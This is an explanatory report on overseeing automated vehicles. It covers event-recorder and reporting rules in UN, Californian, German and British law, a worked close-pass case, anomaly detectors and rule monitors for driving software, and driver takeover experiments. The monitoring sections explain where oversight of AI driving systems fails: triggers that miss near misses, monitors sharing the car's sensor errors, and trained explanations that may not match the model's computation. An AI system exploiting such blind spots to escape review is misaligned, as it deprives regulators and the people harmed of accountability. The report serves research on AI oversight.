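Regulators are already working on amendments. GlobalAutoRegs documents a meeting in Sydney in October 2026 at which the Commission proposed measurable criteria for each class of event, an emergency plan for fleet-wide failures, and an explicit process for turning findings into corrective action. A British paper criticised the definition of a critical occurrence as logically inconsistent.

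The Commission also wants makers to track warning signs such as near misses. It tested two indicators on American driving data containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes: the distance to the road user ahead, and time-to-collision, which is that distance divided by the closing speed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, distance scored 0.883 and time-to-collision 0.832 at telling crashes from normal driving. Those are good results for crashes, but both indicators are measured along the direction of travel, so they don't cover a cyclist beside the car.

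### What the recorder keeps

The legally required event log is the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, it records time-stamped events, such as someone switching the ADS on or off, the car leaving the conditions its makers designed it for, or the ADS starting a fallback to a safer state. It also stores a detailed series of measurements of the car's motion and sensor data, but only around a trigger such as a collision.

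The list of events mainly helps establish whether the ADS or a human was driving. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research organisation TRL, explains that the detailed series can show how the car braked, signalled and used its lights in response to other road users. TRL describes the challenge as finding a set of data that can be used to understand near misses and emergency manoeuvres as well as collisions.

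The detailed series includes images, and a correction from April 2026, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), makes them mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. The drafting group accepted the correction, and the package the forum adopted in June includes changes to the recording specifications, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The adopted text therefore very probably contains the 14-second window. At 40 km/h a car covers about 78 metres in seven seconds, so the images would show its approach to a parked van but not much before that.

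The choice of triggers matters more than the length of the window, because no images are kept without a trigger. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a 2025 Commission proposal to use time-to-collision as a trigger, and a position on it filed by industry groups. For heavy vehicles, the same groups argued in 2026 that sudden deceleration was too sensitive a trigger for data that has to last several months, and that a detected collision was more useful. A lorry that saved images at every sharp stop would soon fill its memory or overwrite older events, but a collision trigger would leave out every near miss.

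Some overrides may also go unrecorded. According to one of the British papers from October, there is no record for remote termination, in which someone disables the ADS from a distance until the order is lifted.

### Handing over and obeying the police

Regulation 185 also governs how a person takes control from the driver's seat. In October, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed tightening these provisions so that the ADS must keep the car under safe control until the handover is complete. If the user is not suitably engaged when the time allowed for the handover runs out, the car would abandon the handover and enter a "mitigated risk condition", the UN term for a minimal risk condition. The user would count as engaged only if they were in a position to work the controls, looked at the relevant areas and responded appropriately. The user's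 power to override would then depend on the car's assessment of them. That is sensible when the user is half asleep, but less so when the assessment is wrong.

The ADS must also have strategies for detecting and responding to instructions from police officers and other "road safety agents". This matters because driverless cars have sometimes failed to obey police signals. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* gives examples such as pulling over, giving way, moving aside and not overtaking. Instructions may come through lights, sirens, spoken messages or signs. A car with a fallback user may hand over to that person. In other cases the maker may rely on remote intervention or let the officer drive.

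Drafters disagreed about how far people could respond to instructions on the software's behalf. A change request in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* would have made the ADS responsible for responding to instructions as well as detecting them, and would have deleted the examples of remote intervention. A later proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would allow the ADS to be switched off so that another strategy can take over. Both versions require the software to detect the instruction first, so neither would refer an officer's wave to a remote operator if the car mistook it for a pedestrian's gesture.

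The UN drafters have left remote assistance itself for later. California and Germany already have rules for it.

### California's rules of April 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces them, and the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the details.

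California's rules abolish the disengagement report, the best-known source of data on driverless cars in the state. Companies testing cars had to report when the self-driving mode switched off because of a failure, or when the test driver had to take over for safety. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* argues that these reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", partly because they included routine and precautionary interventions. Companies must now report a test driver's takeover only if it follows a malfunction or degradation that stops the self-driving system from driving reliably.

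That makes the figures cleaner, but it probably removes a useful kind of evidence. A test driver might take the wheel because the car is about to squeeze past a cyclist, even though every sensor and computer is working normally. The driver has then corrected the car's judgement, but the company may have nothing to report under the new definition.

Companies must also report immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The company must give the speed limit, the length of the stop in minutes and the attempts to move the car. It must also say whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stopped on rail tracks, and whether other cars from the same maker stopped at the same time. Whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle is closer to a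 moral fact than anything in the UN recorder. But a car that holds up an ambulance for thirty seconds and then drives on has not been immobilised, so the company does not have to report the delay under this rule.

Companies must report hard braking when a car slows by at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The report includes the type of object that the car perceived as the reason for braking. This duty applies only to cars on a testing permit, while companies must report immobilisations under both testing and commercial permits.

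Several rules limit how long people can take to respond. Since July 2026, remote staff who know the vehicle's situation have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, one call to Waymo was on hold for 53 minutes. Officials can also declare an emergency zone, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. This limit applies only to sending the instruction. How soon the street clears depends on the traffic and the cars.

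Remote assistants and remote drivers need a driving licence and training. They must be able to immobilise the car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow first responders' instructions. The DMV accepts foreign licences, so the staff may work abroad. Limits on working hours apply to remote drivers of heavy vehicles but not to those of robotaxis. These standards help ensure that someone competent is available, but they do not cover when an assistant should let a car cross a solid line.

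A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to its maker. The maker must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent because of danger to others. The DMV may then ask for video, speeds, distances and the steering and braking commands. The Assembly paper points out that the notice has no specified penalty, and that the police need not send the DMV a copy, so the DMV may have trouble checking that every notice arrives.

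The DMV has better sanctions than it used to, when it could only suspend or revoke a permit or do nothing. It can now also shrink a fleet, restrict the area, hours or weather in which the fleet operates, or require a person in the car. It could bar a company with a pattern of close passes from the streets where they happen, but only if it learns of the pattern.

### Germany and Britain

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 sets out part of what a driverless car must do when harm is unavoidable. The automated driving system (ADS) must try to avoid and reduce harm. If it can protect only some of the interests at stake, it must give human life the highest priority, so it should hit a parked car rather than a person. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics such as age or sex. The Act does not specify whether the car should endanger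 one person to spare two.

The Act also creates the role of technical supervisor, a human who can switch off the driving function remotely and approve certain manoeuvres. If the car could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must enter a minimal risk condition, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to decide whether to approve it. The car must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor has ordered it.

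The Act is the clearest case of a legislature letting a person decide when to make a moral exception to traffic rules. If a delivery van blocks the lane completely, the car stops and a human supervisor decides whether it may cross the line. The case with the van, the cyclist and the ambulance is harder. The car can continue lawfully once the cyclist has cleared the gap, so it may wait without consulting the supervisor. The ambulance is the reason to consult the supervisor, but the Act's test is whether the car can lawfully continue.

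German law also has broader recording requirements. It requires data to be stored when the supervisor intervenes, when the car makes an unplanned lane change or swerve, when operations are disrupted, and in conflict situations, including accidents and near-accidents. The data include speed, acceleration, position and when the supervisor approved a manoeuvre, but not the supervisor's reasons.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains no comparable ranking of harms. It requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles and lay it before Parliament. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally", and the Act defines "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic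 infraction. That leaves some room for a policy of crossing a line in exceptional cases, although the Act does not say which cases.

The British Act is clearer about who is responsible for the car. Every authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its maker or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. A person in the driver's seat is generally not criminally liable for the driving while the system is on. Vehicles with no such person need a licensed operator. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, wrote in July that Britain had yet to develop the secondary legislation and guidance on authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring vehicles in use.

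### The log of a close pass

Suppose a robotaxi travelling at 40 km/h overtakes a cyclist riding at 18 km/h and leaves 60 centimetres between its mirror and her elbow. It is alongside her for about a second. She wobbles but rides on, and the car does not brake. The times and values in the log below are invented, and the last column shows how the UN recording rules apply.

| Time | Entry | Must the recorder keep it? |
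|---|---|---|
| 08:02:10 | ADS switched on | Yes, as a time-stamped event |
| 08:14:31 | Object ahead: cyclist, 18 km/h | Only around a trigger, as sensor data |
| 08:14:33 | Speed 40 km/h, brakes off, steering slightly left | Only around a trigger |
| 08:14:34 | Images of the cyclist beside the car | Only around a trigger |
| 08:31:45 | ADS switched off | Yes, as a time-stamped event |

There was no collision, so a collision trigger would not fire. A time-to-collision trigger probably would not fire either, because the car's path runs beside the cyclist. In that case, the compulsory record of the trip consists of the first and last lines, which show only that the ADS was driving. The company may well keep more for its own engineers, but it decides what to keep and for how long.

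California's reports would not cover the event because the car did not brake, stop or malfunction. State law requires drivers to leave cyclists at least three feet (about 91 centimetres), so an officer who saw the pass could issue a notice of noncompliance. German law might require the car to store data if the pass counts as a near-accident, but the car's software would have to recognise it as one.

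Most of these triggers depend on an impact or on the car's reaction. A test car that brakes hard for the cyclist on a fast enough road triggers a report in California, and one that swerves must store data in Germany. A car that passes her without reacting may leave almost no record, even though it behaved the worst of the three.

Suppose that the mirror clips her handlebar hard enough to register as a collision. A reviewer gets 14 seconds of images, speeds and sensor data, and can estimate the gap and see that the car identified a cyclist. The reviewer still cannot tell why the car passed her. The software may have measured the gap correctly and accepted it because of the solid line. It may have estimated the gap at 1.2 metres when it was 0.6. Or engineers may have set the penalty for delay too high. A wrong estimate calls for better perception, while the other two explanations call for a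 change of policy. Different people would have to answer for each of the three.

### An "ethical black box"

The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed a different kind of recorder in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), modelled on the aircraft flight recorder. They argued that robots should continuously record sensor data and relevant internal states so that investigators could find out why a machine acted as it did. Continuous recording needs no trigger, so it would also capture a close pass, at least until the recorder overwrote the data from that trip.

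A driverless car's record of reasons could list the options the software considered and the penalty it gave each one. For the close pass, the entry might read: pass at 0.6 metres, 42; wait behind the cyclist, 55; cross the line, 300. A reviewer would see that the software had measured the gap correctly and chosen the option with the lowest penalty, and could work out that a slightly higher penalty for close passes would have made the car wait. Neither the UN rules on recorders nor California's reporting rules require an entry like this.

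Such an entry shows why the car made its choice, but not whether that choice was justified. Somebody set the penalty for crossing the line at 300, and the log would need to identify the software version and the design decision behind that number before anyone could ask them why. Companies may be reluctant to keep such records because a victim's lawyer could also request them.

Some newer systems may have no such list to record because they are end-to-end, meaning that a single AI model handles the whole task from perception to decision. Japan warned in its paper for the October meeting that investigators can see little of how such a system reaches decisions, and that it is hard to reproduce an event or find its root cause. Engineers could also train the model to write an explanation, but the explanation might not match the computation that moved the car. A regulator that wanted recorded reasons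 might therefore have to regulate the design of the software as well as the recorder.

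## Engineering tests of anomaly flags and rule monitors

When a car passes a cyclist too closely without reacting, it would leave a better record if its software detected and flagged the pass. Engineers build such flags in two main ways. A statistical detector scores how much an input differs from the training data. A rule monitor checks the car's path against a rule that a computer can test. Some researchers have also tried to check moral norms directly.

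### How a statistical detector works

A typical detector begins with a neural network that has learned to recognise known classes, such as road, car and cyclist. For each pixel of a camera image, the network gives every class a probability. The simplest score is then:

> anomaly score = 1 − highest class probability

If the network gives a pixel a 97% chance of being road, the pixel's anomaly score is 0.03. If the most likely class has only a 40% chance, the score is 0.60, because no known class fits well. Engineers choose a threshold, and the software flags every pixel that scores above it. In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) set the threshold at 0.1 and use a second stage of the network to turn the flagged areas into outlines of objects.

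Lowering a detector's threshold catches more anomalies but also flags more ordinary road. To compare detectors, researchers often set each one's threshold so that it catches 95% of the anomalous pixels, then measure the share of normal pixels it also flags. Mu and colleagues list these shares on three standard sets of test images for LARAD and other detectors, including OoDDINO and UEM from 2025 and PixOOD from 2026.

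| Detector | Unusual objects (SMIYC Anomaly) | Small obstacles (SMIYC Obstacle) | RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARAD | 2.51% | 0.07% | 3.96% |
| OoDDINO | 7.70% | 0.05% | 4.78% |
| UEM | 4.70% | 0.10% | 8.95% |
| PixOOD | 54.33% | 0.30% | 4.30% |

Most of these results are good, but they depend heavily on the images. PixOOD wrongly flags more than half of the normal pixels in one image set and 0.3% in another. A robotaxi company would have to test a detector on its own streets to find out which figure is closer to the rate there.

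Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when anomalies are rare. In *ReinSeg*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) tested a detector that combines cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Their test data held 193.9 million laser points, including 87,499 from unexpected objects. When the detector caught 95% of those anomalous points, it also flagged 20.55 million normal points, compared with 67.54 million for the detector they built on. Its false-alarm rate was 10.6%, but it flagged about 250 normal points for every anomalous point it caught.

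### Unusual scenes and wrong actions

These detectors respond mainly to unfamiliar appearance, which Mu and colleagues regard as a weakness. A traffic cone looks the same at the roadside, where it is harmless, as it does in the lane, where it is dangerous. They trained their network to take position into account, using more than 6,000 images they made by moving background objects in street photographs onto the road. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) uses the term "semantic anomaly" for such cases, in which each object is recognisable but the arrangement is unusual.

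Even a detector that had learned where objects usually appear would have little to flag behind the parked van, because the van, the cyclist and the ambulance are all roughly where one would expect them.

A detector of unusual inputs might still be useful if cars mostly went wrong in unusual scenes. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested this in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, using VAD, an AI model that plans a path from camera images. They counted a failure when the planned path strayed more than two metres on average from the human driver's path, or led to a collision that the human driver's path avoided. Two measures of how unusual an input was scored 0.500 and 0.526 at picking out the failures, where 0.5 is guessing. A monitor trained on examples of failure scored 0.900, using only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path. Measures of unusualness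 did better on a second task, drawing a map of the lanes, where the best scored 0.729.

The researchers also tried to predict when a planned path would come within a metre of a vehicle or pedestrian, the study's nearest equivalent to a close pass. This was one of the hardest failures to predict, and no monitor scored above 0.71.

Their main measure of failure also uses the human driver's behaviour as the standard, so a planner that squeezed past a cyclist would count as a success if the human had done the same.

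Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, judge the car's action instead of the scene. Stopping for a fire hose across the road is right, while stopping for a stop sign printed on a billboard is wrong, though both scenes are odd. Their monitor has two steps:

1. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, receives 2.5 seconds of video from before the outcome. It gives the action the scene requires: continue, slow, stop or wait.
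2. The model then receives a short description of what the car actually did and compares the two. A mismatch raises a flag.

On 235 computer-generated clips, the monitor caught 85 of 110 wrong actions and raised 15 false alarms on 125 correct ones. A simpler version that judged the video in one step caught 59 and raised 9 false alarms.

In a variant of the test, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for the billboard, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to an odd-looking hazard, which are usually more dangerous. The variant took a median of 47 seconds per clip on a data-centre chip, which is fast enough for reviewing logs but too slow to help a car while it is driving.

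The comparison is also coarse. It treats "continue" and "slow" as compatible, so a car that should have slowed for a cyclist but kept its speed would pass. It also has no category for how much room the car left the cyclist.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Rarity matters as much for whole events as for laser points. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet drives 1,000,000 miles a day and that one morally important event happens every 10,000 miles, or 100 a day. Suppose also that a detector catches 90 of these events and raises one false flag every 100 miles.

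| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real events flagged | 90% of 100 | 90 |
| False flags | 1,000,000 ÷ 100 | 10,000 |
| All flags | 90 + 10,000 | 10,090 |
| Share that are real | 90 ÷ 10,090 | 0.9% |
| Review time at two minutes each | 10,090 × 2 minutes | about 336 hours |

The company would need 42 people on eight-hour shifts just to look at each day's flags. For half the flags to be real, the detector could raise only 90 false ones a day, or one every 11,000 miles, without missing more events than it already does.

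A second monitor could check each flag before a person does. If it had the same error rates as the two-step monitor in Adejumo and colleagues' main test, it would keep about 70 of the 90 real flags and 1,200 of the 10,000 false ones. Review time would fall to about 42 hours, and 5.5% of the remaining flags would be real. But the fleet would miss 30 of every 100 events instead of 10. The error rates also come from generated clips and may not hold on real streets.

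A monitor can also wait for more evidence before raising a flag. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats this as a trade-off that the user sets, in which a stricter limit on false alarms usually means slower detection. The delay is acceptable for a reviewer reading logs the next day, but not for a remote assistant who needs to help the ambulance.

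Missed events are harder to deal with than false flags, because nothing marks them. In the invented fleet, someone watching randomly chosen footage would have to watch 100,000 miles of it on average to find one of the ten events the detector missed. The company would learn its false-alarm rate in a day, but it could run the detector for months without a good estimate of how many events the detector was missing.

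### How a rule monitor works

A rule monitor needs a rule, such as California's three-foot (0.91-metre) minimum gap for cyclists, but no examples of normal driving. Engineers often write such rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about values that change over time. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for driving software, uses two of the notation's operators. "Always" means a condition holds at every moment in a period, and "eventually" means it holds at least once. Leaving the cyclist enough room is an "always" rule, while returning to the lane within ten seconds of overtaking would be an "eventually" rule.

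The monitor can also calculate how far the car was from breaking the rule, or how badly it broke it:

> margin = smallest gap during the pass − required gap

For a pass at 60 centimetres, the margin is 0.60 − 0.91 = −0.31 metres, and a negative margin raises a flag. This check would catch the close pass that leaves almost nothing in the legally required record.

The monitor would give a warning only if the car measured the gap correctly. If the software wrongly put the gap at 1.2 metres, the margin would be +0.29 and the monitor would give no warning. A monitor that relies on the same sensors and software as the car is subject to the same errors.

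When there are several rules, someone also has to decide how much each one matters. *ScenicRules* gives each rule a weight and adds up the weights of the rules the car breaks. In its example, a path that breaks the "no collision" and "right clearance" rules scores 8 + 1 = 9.

### A monitor for Chinese traffic law

Writing rules by hand is slow, and traffic codes are long. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, used a language model to do much of the work:

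1. The researchers split five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions, each covering one kind of situation.
2. They drew up 227 tags for features such as road layout, signs, weather and other road users. The language model learned to match the tags to the provisions.
3. The system describes the current situation with the same tags. A provision applies if the situation has all of its tags.
4. The language model turns each provision that applies into things the car must do and must not do. For example, the car must not overtake a vehicle that is signalling a left turn.
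5. The monitor compares the movements of the car and other road users with these requirements and flags violations in real time.

The researchers put the monitor in the boot of each car at a national competition for 20 driving systems from research institutions. The cars drove on real roads while software added virtual traffic. More than half of the systems failed to give way properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians at crossings, and 85% crossed lane markings illegally or straddled them. The researchers suggest that many systems represent other road users as physical objects but do not represent who has priority, so they would treat an ambulance as just a large moving object.

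The researchers designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations, so these figures are not violation rates for ordinary driving. Experts confirmed that the monitor's results were accurate, which suggests few false alarms. The paper does not report how many violations the monitor missed. There is some reason to expect misses, because in a separate test about a quarter of the tags that the language model assigned to provisions were wrong. A wrong extra tag makes a provision apply in fewer situations than it should, so the monitor would miss some violations. It is unclear how many such errors reached the competition.

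In the case of the parked van, a monitor with rules against both crossing the solid line and holding up the ambulance would flag the car whichever it did. The report would be correct, but a reviewer would still have to decide whether the car had done the right thing. Jian and colleagues accept that future systems need a way to handle justified departures from the rules.

### Supervision by the reasons of affected people

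Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, try to build the tracking condition, that a system should respond to the relevant human reasons, into a monitor. It gives the car a score between 0 and 1 from each of three points of view:

- **Policymaker.** The score is 1 while the car stays on its own side of the road and falls as it moves further across the centre line.
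- **Cyclist.** The score falls when the car comes within eight metres, and falls further if it stays that close for more than five seconds.
- **Driver.** The score falls after ten seconds stuck within 12 metres of the cyclist.

If any score drops below 0.7, the car plans a new path. The planner may then temporarily reduce the penalty for entering a prohibited lane.

In the simulation, a car followed a cyclist on a narrow road. Without the monitor, the car stayed behind her and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the monitor, the car broke the rules because of the driver's impatience, not the cyclist's discomfort. The driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, and the car then crossed into the other lane, overtook the cyclist and reached its goal in 18 seconds.

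The researchers chose the three points of view themselves and took the distances and times from earlier studies of cyclists and drivers. The result depends a good deal on those choices. At the paper's settings, overtaking with a gap of 60 centimetres would score about 0.23 for the cyclist's safety, and a considerate gap of 1.5 metres would score about 0.27. Both are far below 0.7, so the monitor would flag practically every pass, including considerate ones. Eight metres may be a sensible limit for following a cyclist, but the monitor needs a separate limit for overtaking.

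The monitor signals when someone's reasons are not being met. Suryana and colleagues state that it does not resolve conflicts between the three points of view; the planner's weights determine what happens next.

### Enforcing rules while a machine runs

Runtime enforcement changes what the machine does, whereas a flag leaves the response to someone or something else. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built such a system for a care robot, but its format would also suit driving. Each rule has a default and a list of exceptions, and the robot follows the last exception that applies. Under one rule, the robot by default shows a patient the next exercise after a minute's rest. If the patient has done too few repetitions, the robot encourages them instead, and if the exercise has caused a physical problem, it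 suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

A rule for the parked van might require the car to stay behind the solid line unless an ambulance is waiting and the opposite lane is clear, in which case the car should cross. This improves on a flat prohibition because it states when the exception applies, but whoever writes the rule has to anticipate the ambulance.

The researchers tested nine rules on 750 random combinations of conditions. The system chose the expected response every time, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. But the expected responses came from the same rules, so the perfect score shows that the software follows its rules, not whether the rules are good.

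The researchers wrote the rules and revised them after interviewing four academic experts, who did not always agree. Two experts thought the robot was protecting a patient's autonomy when it withheld the patient's data for lack of consent, while another thought it was only meeting a legal requirement. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may not cover every ethically relevant situation.

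### Testing for consistent choices

*Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a pre-release test that doesn't require specifying the right answer to a dilemma. The tester runs a scenario, changes one feature, runs it again and checks whether the car responds to the change as it should. If only a pedestrian's age, sex or skin tone changes, for instance, the car should do exactly the same thing.

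The paper's three other principles are that the car should hit an animal rather than a human, cause as few casualties as possible, and favour pedestrians who are obeying the traffic rules. All four principles come from the Moral Machine (a worldwide online survey about crash dilemmas), German ethics guidelines, theories of human values and other survey research. For the last, the paper cites a survey in which 86% of people would hit a girl crossing on red rather than swerve into an elderly woman crossing on green.

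In a simulator, a car approached a crossing at speeds such as 100 km/h, too fast to stop. It tended to hit a child in the left lane rather than an adult straight ahead, and in another scenario it hit a pedestrian rather than a boar. The paper presents these results as illustrations and gives no violation rates. The first result may not show a preference for adults, since the software might have detected the child late or favoured one lane. Swapping the positions of the two pedestrians would help to tell these explanations apart.

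Consistency is also a limited standard. A car that leaves every cyclist 60 centimetres, whatever their age or sex, passes the fairness test.

### Norms that nobody has written down

All these methods need someone to supply a norm first, as training data, a statute, a score or a pair of scenarios. The main objection to relying on flags is that conduct can match the norm and still be wrong. Human drivers in Portland stopped less often for black pedestrians. If a car learned from such driving, a statistical detector trained on the same data would not flag its behaviour as unusual. A rule monitor could flag each failure to stop, but no single flag would reveal the pattern. The paired test could reveal it if someone thought to vary skin tone.

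The objection is strongest against detectors of unusual inputs, and the near-chance scores in Advani and colleagues' planning test support it. It is weaker against Adejumo and colleagues' monitor, because the vision-language model used its general training, not a rule written for each scene, to infer what a fire hose or a painted sign required. Such a monitor could in principle detect a wrong that its designers never listed.

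So far the evidence for that is modest. The monitor missed 21 of the 40 failures to react, and the researchers chose part of its instructions by testing more than 30 wordings on the same clips, which probably inflated the results. They also decided which actions were correct. But they used a fairly small open model, and a stronger one may well do better.

Defenders of flags can reply that engineers can add norms as cases come to light. After a cyclist complains about a close pass, engineers can write the clearance rule, install it in every car and search stored data for earlier examples. Adding rules need not mean rebuilding the machine, since De Sanctis and colleagues keep their rules separate from the robot's main software.

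This works well for problems that recur in much the same form, but less well for new ones. Adejumo and colleagues gave their model extra training on some of their clips, and it was then right 94% of the time on other clips of the same scenarios. But on groups of scenarios left out of that training, the extra training lowered the model's accuracy from 82% to about 74%.

Someone also has to find the first case without a flag, perhaps a cyclist who complains, a police officer who sees the pass or a reviewer who happens to watch the right minute of video.

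People may also disagree about what the rule should be. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, argue that ethical expectations differ between people and change over time, so designers cannot list them all in advance. They want designers to specify how a system should collect and revise people's preferences within fixed limits set by law and safety. Their position paper uses a drone as its example and reports no experiment, but the same problem arises with cars. Requiring a wider gap for cyclists makes cars wait behind them longer, which delays passengers and the traffic behind, so whoever sets the gap decides how much delay to accept for cyclists' comfort.

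## Experiments on how well people supervise and take over

When a flag or a rule monitor passes a problem to a person, the result depends on what that person notices and how quickly they can act. Researchers have studied this mostly in driving simulators, where the car drives itself for a few minutes and then hands control back because of an obstacle or a pedestrian. The researchers measure what the driver does.

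### Why a reliable machine is hard to supervise

People are poor at watching for events that hardly ever happen. Their attention drifts when the road is quiet, and every uneventful trip increases their trust in the system. In *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, Banks, Shaw and Large cite the design researcher Donald Norman's view that automation is most dangerous when it behaves reliably most of the time. A mistake every few months will not keep a driver alert the way a mistake every ten minutes would.

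The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about the "irony of automation" in 1983. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) applies the phrase to Level 2 cars, which are supposed to relieve drivers but require them to keep watching a system they cannot fully control. These drivers are still legally responsible for the car, but often lack the training or information to supervise it well.

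A driver who has stopped watching also has to rebuild what psychologists call situation awareness, which is seeing what is around the car, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. A driver can see a cyclist behind a parked van at a glance but needs longer to realise that she is about to pull out, and one who grabs the wheel before then may steer into her path.

### Takeovers with three to eight seconds' notice

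Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, timed this recovery in 15 drivers, on a test platform that combined a simulator with vehicle hardware. The drivers played games, chatted or watched videos while the car drove at 60, 80 or 100 km/h. They heard a beep as the signal to take over 4 or 5 seconds before the car would reach an obstacle in their lane, although the paper labels some results as 6 seconds. The researchers tracked the drivers' eyes, steering and arm muscles.

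| What the driver recovers | Sign of recovery | Usual period after the beep |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the scene | Eyes stop scanning and settle on the road ahead | 0–6 seconds |
| Steering decisions | Driver looks a steady distance ahead | 2.5–15 seconds |
| Physical control | Arm muscles work together steadily | 2.5–11 seconds |

For about the first second, drivers hardly steered. They then oversteered, and their steering settled after about six seconds, by which time a car at constant speed would already have reached the obstacle. They also chose a path before their eyes had finished scanning, novices by 2.5 to 3.5 seconds and skilled drivers by 1 to 1.5 seconds. Eye movements and muscle signals are only indirect evidence of understanding, and only four of the drivers were novices. Still, a driver who steers before taking in the scene cannot be weighing the interests of everyone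 in it.

In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) gave drivers eight seconds to take over at 110 km/h. The drivers had been reading text on a side screen for about six minutes when the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle. Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane, and the nearer one entered the blind spot three seconds after the takeover request. Of the 113 drivers in the analysis, 50 collided with another vehicle, usually the first of the faster cars. Among the other 63 drivers, 41 gave themselves more time by stopping or slowing sharply, then changed lanes after both cars had passed. The drivers who avoided a collision also remembered the surrounding traffic somewhat better.

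That 44% collision rate does not apply to ordinary takeovers, because the researchers chose a scenario that had split drivers roughly in half in an earlier study. However, they excluded five people for technical problems or improper manoeuvres, such as losing control or not responding.

Some drivers can need more notice than others. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Age-related effects of executive function on takeover performance in automated driving*, gave 35 younger and 35 older drivers four seconds to take over at 90 km/h, with a stationary truck 100 metres ahead. When the drivers had been doing a listening task, the older group steered less steadily and more cautiously than the younger group.

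In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) restricted what drivers could see by adapting the console of a surgical robot, which shows the scene only to someone whose head is in the viewer. Fifteen drivers typed a text message with their heads outside the viewer until an alarm sounded, three seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian. The pedestrian stepped into the road in two of the four scenarios, and the alarm was false in the other two.

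Drivers took over after an average of 2.8 seconds in runs that ended in a collision and 2.7 seconds in the rest, so how quickly they did so made no clear difference. In both cases, they had only a fraction of a second left to avoid the pedestrian. Awareness seemed to matter more, as drivers who answered more questions about the scene correctly had fewer collisions in the last two scenarios. Across all four scenarios, however, the link was weak enough to be due to chance, and most of the collisions were with the kerb.

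### Average times and slow drivers

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers and defines takeover time as the interval between the request to take over and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. An earlier analysis it cites, covering 520 cases, found an average of 2.72 seconds, but averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within studies, a minority of drivers usually take much longer than the rest, so a car that allows only the average time will give them too little.

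Recommendations for how much notice to give drivers before they must take over range from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated that the recommended notice was on average six seconds longer than the drivers' takeover time, which leaves time to complete a manoeuvre as well as start one. If the notice is very long, drivers may mistake the request for a false alarm.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had no handheld device or visual task, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. It found no consistent effect of age on takeover time. Older drivers could still steer unsteadily afterwards, as they did in Peng and colleagues' experiment, because how soon drivers first touch the controls is a poor guide to how well they then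 drive. According to Banks and colleagues, drivers can need 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after a handover. At 100 km/h, a car travels about a kilometre in that time.

### Which choices fit into the distance

The table shows how far a car travels at constant speed.

| Time | At 50 km/h | At 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds (average takeover) | 38 m | 76 m |
| 4 seconds | 56 m | 111 m |
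| 10 seconds | 139 m | 278 m |
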